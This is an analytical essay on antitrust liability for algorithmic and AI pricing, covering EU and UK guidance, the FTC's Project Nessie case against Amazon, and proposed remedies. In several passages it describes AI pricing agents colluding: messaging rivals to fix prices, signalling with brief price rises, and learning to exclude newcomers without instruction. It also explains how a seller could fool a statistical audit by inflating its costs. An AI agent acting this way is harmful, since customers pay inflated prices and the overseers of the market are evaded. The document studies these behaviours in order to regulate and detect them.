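In its guidelines on cooperation between competitors, the European Commission rejects the defence that no one decided the prices. Firms cannot avoid liability "on the ground that their prices were determined by algorithms" (quoted in Prompers and colleagues). The Commission compares an algorithm to an employee or consultant working under the firm's direction or control. If courts accept the comparison, a firm is liable for its own pricing agent as it is for its sales staff, and the three exceptions in *VM Remonts* matter only for what the vendor does out of the firm's sight.

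The comparison is most useful when agents communicate. If the shops' agents emailed each other about prices, as the models in the vending-machine simulation did, the emails would reveal each shop's plans to the other, and neither owner could escape liability by proving that no employee had seen them. The comparison is less convincing when an agent's vendor can change its behaviour overnight, because the shop then uses the agent but has little control over how it behaves.

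The CMA takes the same position. Conventus Law quotes it as saying that "businesses remain responsible for the outcomes of AI-driven pricing and commercial decisions". According to the CMA's *AI and collusion* (2026), a firm may be breaking the law if it can reasonably expect that a recommended price draws on a competitor's confidential information, even if nobody has told it so. This is close to the foreseeability condition in *VM Remonts*, but it omits the condition that the firm accepted the risk. The CMA also warns vendors that they may be liable for advising competitors on the basis of each one's confidential data. It suggests that firms using language models test how the wording of their instructions affects prices and explicitly tell the models not to collude.

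Guidance does not bind the courts. These statements establish whose act a price is, but they do not make a price illegal if a person could lawfully have charged it.

### Agents that adapt without contact

European law, like American law, lets firms watch their competitors and adapt to them, although Prompers and colleagues note that this is hard to distinguish from illegal signalling. If the two shops use separate agents that learn to charge $3.00 by observing public prices, neither owner has done anything that Article 101 prohibits, because neither had a message to read and no adviser passed figures between them.

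In *Eturas*, the Court of Justice repeated that authorities usually have to infer a concerted practice from coincidences that have no other plausible explanation. The pricing experiments make learned collusion easier to foresee, but they also help the agents' owners here by providing another plausible explanation for high prices.

Some learned behaviour might count as contact. Suppose the office shop's agent raises its price to $3.00 for five minutes at four every morning, when the office is empty, and goes back to $2.00 unless the corner shop's agent follows. No customer is there to see the increase, so its only use is to signal to the competitor. A court could treat it as an indirect way of revealing the shop's plans. It would be much harder for a court to treat an ordinary midday price rise this way, because the shop risks losing customers.

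British law has the same limit, since its ban also requires an agreement or a concerted practice. But the CMA can open a market investigation into a whole market and order changes without establishing whether firms reached any understanding. That could bring the two shops' prices down even if nobody had broken the law.

The EU's rules on dominant firms, in Article 102 of the treaty, may also apply to some learned collusion. Two or more firms can be jointly dominant without an agreement if they tacitly coordinate. They must be able to arrive at a common policy, see whether the others follow it, and expect retaliation if they depart from it. Outsiders must also be too weak to disrupt the policy. In guidelines adopted in September 2026, the European Commission (2026) writes that algorithms can make the first two conditions easier to meet and may therefore lead to more findings of joint dominance.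 It admits that it has rarely used the rule.

The Commission would also have to prove an abuse, since dominance alone is legal, but it would not have to prove that anyone intended the abuse. Suppose two petrol companies sell most of the fuel in a region, and their agents have learned to keep prices high. A newcomer opens a station, and both agents learn to sell below cost nearby until it closes. The CMA cites research by Nikandrova and Parekh in which language-model agents learned strategies for excluding competitors without being instructed to. The two companies could then be liable even if nobody at either had noticed the newcomer. The guidelines deal only with excluding competitors, so they would not cover the high prices drivers paid before the newcomer arrived.

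## Amazon's Project Nessie and liability without agreement

American law also has a competition rule that requires no agreement between firms. The FTC is relying on it in a lawsuit about Project Nessie, an Amazon pricing program. Unlike the owners of the office shop and the corner shop, people at Amazon allegedly set out to raise their competitors' prices, and the competitors' own software then followed Amazon's increases.

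### How Nessie raised prices

Amazon sells many products itself and also hosts other sellers on its site. When Amazon is the seller, its software copies other online stores' prices almost immediately but never undercuts them, according to the FTC's *Opposition to Motion to Dismiss* (2024). In the early 2010s, Amazon began testing whether other stores' software was copying its prices in return. The FTC's *Complaint* (2023) quotes Amazon's finding that "in many cases competitors match us at the higher price."

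For each product, Nessie predicted how likely the store with the lowest price was to follow an increase by Amazon. If that was likely enough, Amazon stopped matching the lowest price and raised its own. If the other store followed, Amazon kept the higher price. Some stores took a while to follow, and until they did, Amazon charged more than they did. The FTC alleges that Amazon accepted this risk as long as other stores followed at least 20 per cent of the time.

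An invented example shows how such a low success rate could still be profitable. Suppose Amazon buys a blender for $40 and sells 100 a day at $50, making $1,000 a day in profit. It raises the price to $54 and waits five days for the other store to follow. While the other store stays at $50, Amazon sells 60 a day and makes $840, which is $160 less per day, so each failed attempt costs $800. If the other store follows after the five days, Amazon sells 95 a day and makes $1,330. Five attempts cost $4,000, and if only one succeeds, the extra $330 a day recovers that in about 12 days.

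The FTC says Nessie earned Amazon an extra $363 million in profit in 2015 and, by Amazon's own calculations, more than $1 billion from 2016 to 2018. In April 2018, customers paid almost $194 million for over 8 million items at prices Nessie had set. The profit figures leave out whatever customers overpaid at other stores that followed Amazon's price increases. They also depend on an estimate of what Amazon would have earned without the program, which Amazon can contest.

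Amazon allegedly switched Nessie on and off at least eight times between 2015 and 2019. It paused the program for the Christmas season and Prime Day, its annual sale, because of "increased media focus and customer traffic". In January 2017 it ran Nessie on twice as many products as before the holidays to make up for the lost profit. The program has been paused since 2019, but in January 2022 Doug Herrington, the head of Amazon's stores business, asked about bringing back "our old friend Nessie".

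An Amazon spokesperson told Courthouse News that Nessie was meant to stop price matching from pushing prices so low that they were "unsustainable", and that Amazon scrapped it years ago because it "didn't work as intended". Price matching can have that effect, since two programs that keep matching each other's cuts may end up pricing below cost. But the FTC alleges that Nessie raised prices on products Amazon was already selling at a profit. If Amazon's own records attribute more than $1 billion to the program, Amazon will also struggle to argue that Nessie failed.

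Amazon also argues that the FTC contradicts itself by attacking it both for matching competitors' lowest prices too often and for "not matching rivals' lowest prices often enough", as JD Supra's *Judge Cuts Unrevealed Slice of FTC's Amazon Case, But a Lot Remains* reports. The two complaints are easier to reconcile than Amazon suggests, because both practices weaken other stores' reasons to charge less. A store gains little from a price cut that Amazon matches within hours, and if Amazon has already raised its price, other stores can raise theirs without losing much. Amazon's argument is stronger if it means that a retailer could struggle to tell which kinds of price matching are legal.

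### Unfair methods of competition

Section 5 of the FTC Act bans unfair methods of competition as well as the unfair and deceptive practices discussed earlier, and the FTC does not have to prove an agreement. Schwartz (2026) points out in *Anticompetitive Interdependence in "Gullible" Pricing Algorithms* that the FTC accuses Amazon of monopolisation under the Sherman Act for other practices, but not for Nessie. Section 1 of the Sherman Act requires an agreement, which the FTC does not allege. Section 2, on monopolies, fits Nessie poorly because it mainly targets conduct that keeps competitors out, and a higher price at Amazon generally helps them.

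Courts have been wary of claims that rest on Section 5 alone. In *Ethyl*, a 1984 case about petrol additives, the FTC challenged pricing practices that each producer had adopted without any agreement. A federal appeals court held that in such cases the FTC must show at least some sign of oppressiveness, such as an anticompetitive purpose or the lack of an independent, legitimate business reason.

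Amazon asked the trial judge in Seattle, John Chun, to dismiss the claim, arguing that Congress had given courts "no administrable standards" for deciding when conduct that is lawful under the Sherman Act is still unfair (Amazon, 2024). On 30 September 2024 Chun let the claim proceed. BCLP's *The FTC and State Case Against Amazon Highlights Risks and Impacts* (2024), a law firm's commentary, calls it the first such claim that a federal court has upheld in over 40 years. As in the casino hotel cases, the ruling concerns only the complaint. ITIF (2024), a technology think tank, criticised Chun for not examining the allegations rigorously enough.

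If the FTC proves its account, Amazon could not argue that no one decided to raise prices. In that account, software picked the products and raised their prices, but people commissioned the tests, set the 20 per cent threshold and decided when to pause Nessie. The FTC also alleges that Nessie's "sole purpose" was to raise prices, which, if proved, would meet even the test in *Ethyl*.

An FTC win would not get customers their money back, because the FTC can't obtain refunds for an unfair method of competition and customers can't sue under the FTC Act. The FTC can seek an order against a firm that is breaking the law or is about to. That is probably why the complaint emphasizes Herrington's question and how easily Amazon could restart a program it paused in 2019. New Jersey and Pennsylvania also brought claims over Nessie under their own laws, but Law360 reports that the court dismissed them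 for good in March 2025.

The trial was originally due in October 2026, according to Fortune (2024), but Chun, who will decide the case without a jury, has since moved it to 29 March 2027. In *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials*, Law360 describes a dispute over whether to postpone it again because of a separate Californian case against Amazon. Rhodes (2026) reports in *Price Fixing* that the March date still stood as of 30 November 2026. On 25 November, the two sides answered each other's last major requests before trial, and replies are due on 23 December. Rulings on those requests could narrow the claims.

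### Competitors with "gullible" software

Nessie worked only because other stores' software followed it. Schwartz calls such software "gullible", meaning that it bases its price on a competitor's price and little else. The standard tools for online sellers let the user choose which competitor to track, how far above or below that competitor to price, and a minimum and maximum price. None of these settings checks whether the competitor's price makes sense.

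In 2011, two Amazon sellers offered the same book about flies. One seller's software set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, and the other's software set its price at 1.270589 times the first's, so each full round raised both prices by about 27 per cent. At that rate, a $100 book would pass $20 million after about 52 rounds, and the price of the fly book reached $24 million. A maximum price would have stopped the climb, and customers were unlikely to pay that much anyway. Two sellers who copied each other's price of $30 when the competitive price was $20 would be much harder to notice.

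Schwartz goes further than the FTC's case, arguing that if Amazon's competitors copied its prices blindly, their prices would have risen with Amazon's whether or not Amazon had built Nessie for that purpose. Prices could then stay too high without any firm intending it. A program that copies blindly is also unusually reliable at keeping prices high, because it doesn't undercut even when that would make more money. Schwartz cites a 2023 study by Wang and colleagues, which found that an AI system competing with a simple rule could produce higher prices than two AI systems competing with each other.

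The stores that followed Nessie's price increases would have a good argument that no one there decided to raise prices. They made no agreement, and the FTC does not allege that they wanted prices to rise. Schwartz thinks antitrust law cannot reach them without also threatening useful price matching, and instead proposes a duty of care that would require firms to make sure their pricing software is not unreasonably easy to manipulate.

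### Two agents and two owners who did not know

Amazon allegedly chose the result in its case, but the hardest case for the law is one in which no firm did. Suppose the owners of the office shop and the corner shop each tell a pricing agent only to maximise profit. The agents settle on $3.00 a can instead of the competitive $2.00, and neither owner has noticed.

In the first version, the agents only watch each other's public prices. This is tacit collusion, which Section 1 of the Sherman Act does not cover, as Ogilvie-Thompson explains in *Slaying the Pricing Hydra*.

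Attribution makes no difference here. If a court treated everything the office shop's agent did as the owner's own act, the owner would have looked at the price across the street and decided not to undercut it, which is legal. The owners do not need to argue that no one decided on the price, because they could legally have chosen $3.00 themselves, as long as they did so separately.

The FTC could bring a claim under Section 5, but it would probably fail under *Ethyl* because the owners had no anticompetitive purpose and wanting a profit is an ordinary business reason. The claim would be somewhat stronger against an owner who learned what the agents were doing and changed the settings to keep prices up. The FTC would still have to persuade a court to read Section 5 more broadly than the court did in *Ethyl* in 1984.

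In the second version, the corner shop's agent messages the office shop's agent to suggest that neither sell a can for less than $3.00, and the other agent agrees. If two managers had exchanged these messages, they would have fixed prices, which is illegal per se. Whether the shops have broken Section 1 therefore depends on whether the law attributes the agents' messages to them.

There are good arguments for holding a shop liable when its pricing agent forms a cartel. American law already lets two electronic agents form a binding contract that no individual has reviewed, and it would be odd to hold the shop responsible for its agent's sales but not for its agent's cartel. In *Hydrolevel* (1982), the Supreme Court held an engineers' society liable under antitrust law for people who had misused its name, even though the society had not approved their conduct and did not benefit from it. Those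 people had appeared to act with the society's authority, and an agent that controls a shop's prices would likewise appear to act with the shop's authority.

On the other side, *Hydrolevel* involved human agents, and a tool cannot have the "meeting of minds" that courts look for. The statutes on electronic agents cover sales, not conspiracies. No American court appears to have decided the question. In a civil case, the customers probably have the better argument, because each owner gave the software a manager's power over prices and let it write to competitors. A criminal conviction is much less likely, because the Supreme Court held in 1978 that criminal antitrust offences require intent, and no person here had any.

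The FTC might not need to prove that the two shops agreed. It has long treated an invitation to fix prices as a possible breach of Section 5 even if the competitor never accepts, although most of those cases ended in settlements. The corner shop's agent sent such an invitation, but the FTC would still have to attribute the message to the shop.

Customers pay $3.00 in both versions, so the different treatment can look arbitrary. One traditional reason for it is the practical one that a court can order two managers to stop discussing prices but cannot sensibly order a shopkeeper to forget what the shop across the street charges. This reason is weaker for software, because an owner can stop a program from seeing a price, and an expert can test how the program reacts to one. Most proposals for dealing with learned collusion start from that difference.

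### A ban on rewarding and punishing competitors

American courts usually look for communication between firms, as Chen notes, citing the economist Joseph Harrington. They do this, Harrington argues, because they cannot observe why a manager kept a price high. They can, however, examine a pricing program, so he would ban pricing rules that keep prices up by rewarding a competitor for a high price and punishing it for a low one, whether or not the firms had communicated.

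To apply this to the first version of the case, an expert could copy the office shop's agent and give the copy data showing that the corner shop had cut its price to $2.50. If the copy dropped its price to $1.50 for two weeks and went back to $3.00 as soon as the corner shop did, it would have given up profit to make the corner shop's cut unprofitable. The ban would then apply, even though the owner knew nothing about the agent's response. If the copy instead moved to $2.45 and stayed there, it would just be competing.

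Prices can stay high even when agents barely punish a rival's price cut. In the experiments with GPT-4, agents typically responded to a 10-cent cut by lowering their own price by about a cent. Ogilvie-Thompson cites the economists Zach Brown and Alexander MacKay, who found that competing algorithms tend to raise prices even when collusive strategies are ruled out. The owners in the example could therefore pass Harrington's test and still charge $3.00.

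Harrington could reply that a ban can be useful without catching every high price. He also proposed studying simulated markets first, to identify features that pricing rules have when prices are high but not when they are competitive. Regulators would then ban only those features. This approach is more promising for a learning algorithm that has finished training than for a language model. A language model's response to the same price cut may change with one sentence of its instructions, so an expert would have to test it many times with the instructions the shop used.

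### A statistical audit

In 2024, computer scientists Jason Hartline, Sheng Long and Chenhao Zhang proposed an audit that does not require anyone to understand the algorithm. The auditor uses a seller's records to check whether the seller could have made more money by replacing a price it often charged with a different one, given its competitors' prices at the time. The seller fails the audit if it consistently missed such profits.

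In the simulated market from the pricing experiments, two sellers charging $1.92 each make $34, but either could make $41 by cutting its own price to about $1.66. A seller that stays at $1.92 gives up $7 every period and fails the audit. A seller at the competitive price of $1.47 could not earn more by changing its price, so it passes. The auditor doesn't need messages or evidence of what anyone knew, so the method is well suited to two unwitting shop owners.

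However, the audit assumes that the competitor would have stayed at $1.92. If the competitor had immediately matched the cut to $1.66, each seller would have made only about $29. A seller can therefore fail the audit for refusing a price cut that would have lost it money. A federal appeals court, quoted by Ogilvie-Thompson, has written that the Sherman Act "imposes no duty on firms to compete vigorously", and the audit would in effect create that duty.

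Supporters can answer that declining to cut a price because a competitor would match the cut is tacit collusion, so the audit measures the right thing. That is a fair reply, but it would require Congress to pass a new law and decide whether it should apply to a shopkeeper who sets prices by hand. If it did not, the same $3.00 price would be legal or illegal depending on whether a person or a program had chosen it.

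A seller can also cheat by exaggerating its costs. If its unit cost were $1.00 but it claimed $1.53, then $1.92 would appear to be the most profitable response to a competitor's price of $1.92, and the seller would pass. Hartline and his colleagues acknowledged this problem in later work and suggested accepting only costs that are reasonable for the trade. Checking this is easy for cans of cola, because the wholesaler's invoices show the cost, but much harder for a hotel room or an airline seat, where most of the cost is the same whether or not anyone buys it.

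### Limits on reacting to competitors

Alexander MacKay and the legal scholar Samuel Weinstein argue that pricing algorithms can raise prices without collusion, and that the law should limit how these algorithms react to competitors. The law could bar an algorithm from using competitors' current prices or restrict how often it changes its own.

Undercutting is more attractive when competitors react slowly. In the simulated market, a cut from $1.92 to $1.66 earns an extra $7 a period until the competitor matches it, after which the seller earns about $5 a period less than before. If each period is a day and the competitor matches the next morning, the cut has lost money by the third day. If the competitor may change its price only once a week, the cut earns an extra $49 before it is matched, and losing that gain takes about ten more days. Under a weekly limit, one of the two shops' agents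 might well find that selling below $3.00 is profitable. A ban on using competitors' prices would also have defeated Nessie, because the other stores' software could not have followed Amazon's prices.

The same limits would delay price cuts. If the corner shop lowered its price to $2.50 on Monday, the office shop's agent might have to keep charging $3.00 until the following week. A rule could instead limit only increases. In 2011 Austria introduced a rule that let petrol stations raise their prices once a day but lower them at any time. This protects customers from delayed cuts, but it also lets competitors match a cut at once, which discourages sellers from cutting prices in the first place.

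Slower pricing may not be enough either. Petrol stations in Perth, Australia, must keep their prices unchanged for 24 hours at a time, and the economists David Byrne and Nicolas de Roos found that the stations gradually learned to coordinate anyway. The Perth rules also publish every station's prices, which makes coordination easier. A ban on using competitors' prices would avoid that problem, although an agent could still guess from a sudden fall in its own sales that a competitor had cut its price.

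### An objective standard for software

The legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin describe AI systems as risky agents without intentions. They argue that the law should judge what these systems do by objective standards, such as reasonable care, rather than by intent. In their view, a firm should not be held to a lower standard because it replaced an employee with a program.

This would largely resolve the second version of the case. A reasonable person reading the two agents' messages would see an offer to fix prices and an acceptance. A court could treat the messages as the shops' own and find an agreement, as it would if two managers had written them.

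The approach is much less useful for the first version. A reasonable manager who sets prices independently may charge whatever customers will pay, so an agent that does the same does not fall below any existing standard. Holding the shops liable would first require a legal standard for how much care a firm owes its customers when setting prices.

Schwartz's duty of care, which covers software that is easily fooled, would suit the stores that followed Nessie. A store could meet it fairly cheaply, for example by setting a maximum price and having the software flag any increase that the store's own costs do not explain. But an agent that holds its price at $3.00 because it has learned that price cuts are unprofitable is not gullible in Schwartz's sense, since what it has learned is correct. To cover that agent, the duty would have to extend to software that is too good at keeping prices up,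 and many owners would buy the software for that reason.

### A specialised regulator

In 2017 Andrew Tutt, an American lawyer, proposed an agency for algorithms modelled on the Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines before companies may sell them. Such a regulator could require vendors to test their pricing agents against the agents that competitors are likely to use. If prices stayed high, it could order a design change without finding that anyone had broken the law or, in the case of the two shops, establishing who knew what.

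Chen would also rather regulate how pricing systems are built than widen the definition of collusion. She thinks it is a mistake to analyse software as if it were a person, and would have regulators look at the data it uses, how firmly it commits a firm to a strategy, and whether an outside company supplies it.

*Institutional AI*, the experiment with agents that chose how much of two products to sell, gives some support to outside supervision. One program looked for signs of coordination in the market's results, and another imposed penalties from a published list and kept a record. Neither changed the agents' decisions directly. *Institutional AI* reports that severe collusion fell from 50 to 5.6 per cent of runs, with 90 runs in each condition.

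A real regulator would find this much harder. The supervising program dealt with only two firms in a simple market, and its designers already knew what form the collusion would take. A regulator would face thousands of agents, many of which change whenever a model developer releases an update. It would rarely know the competitive price, and a mistaken order could stop a shop from raising its price when its costs rise.

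The agency could begin with markets that have few sellers and nearly identical products, such as petrol, and look for margins that rose after competitors adopted pricing agents. It would not have to supervise every shop. Wrongly ordering a redesign of the agents would also do less harm than wrongly awarding triple damages, but such an order would not compensate people who had already paid $3.00.
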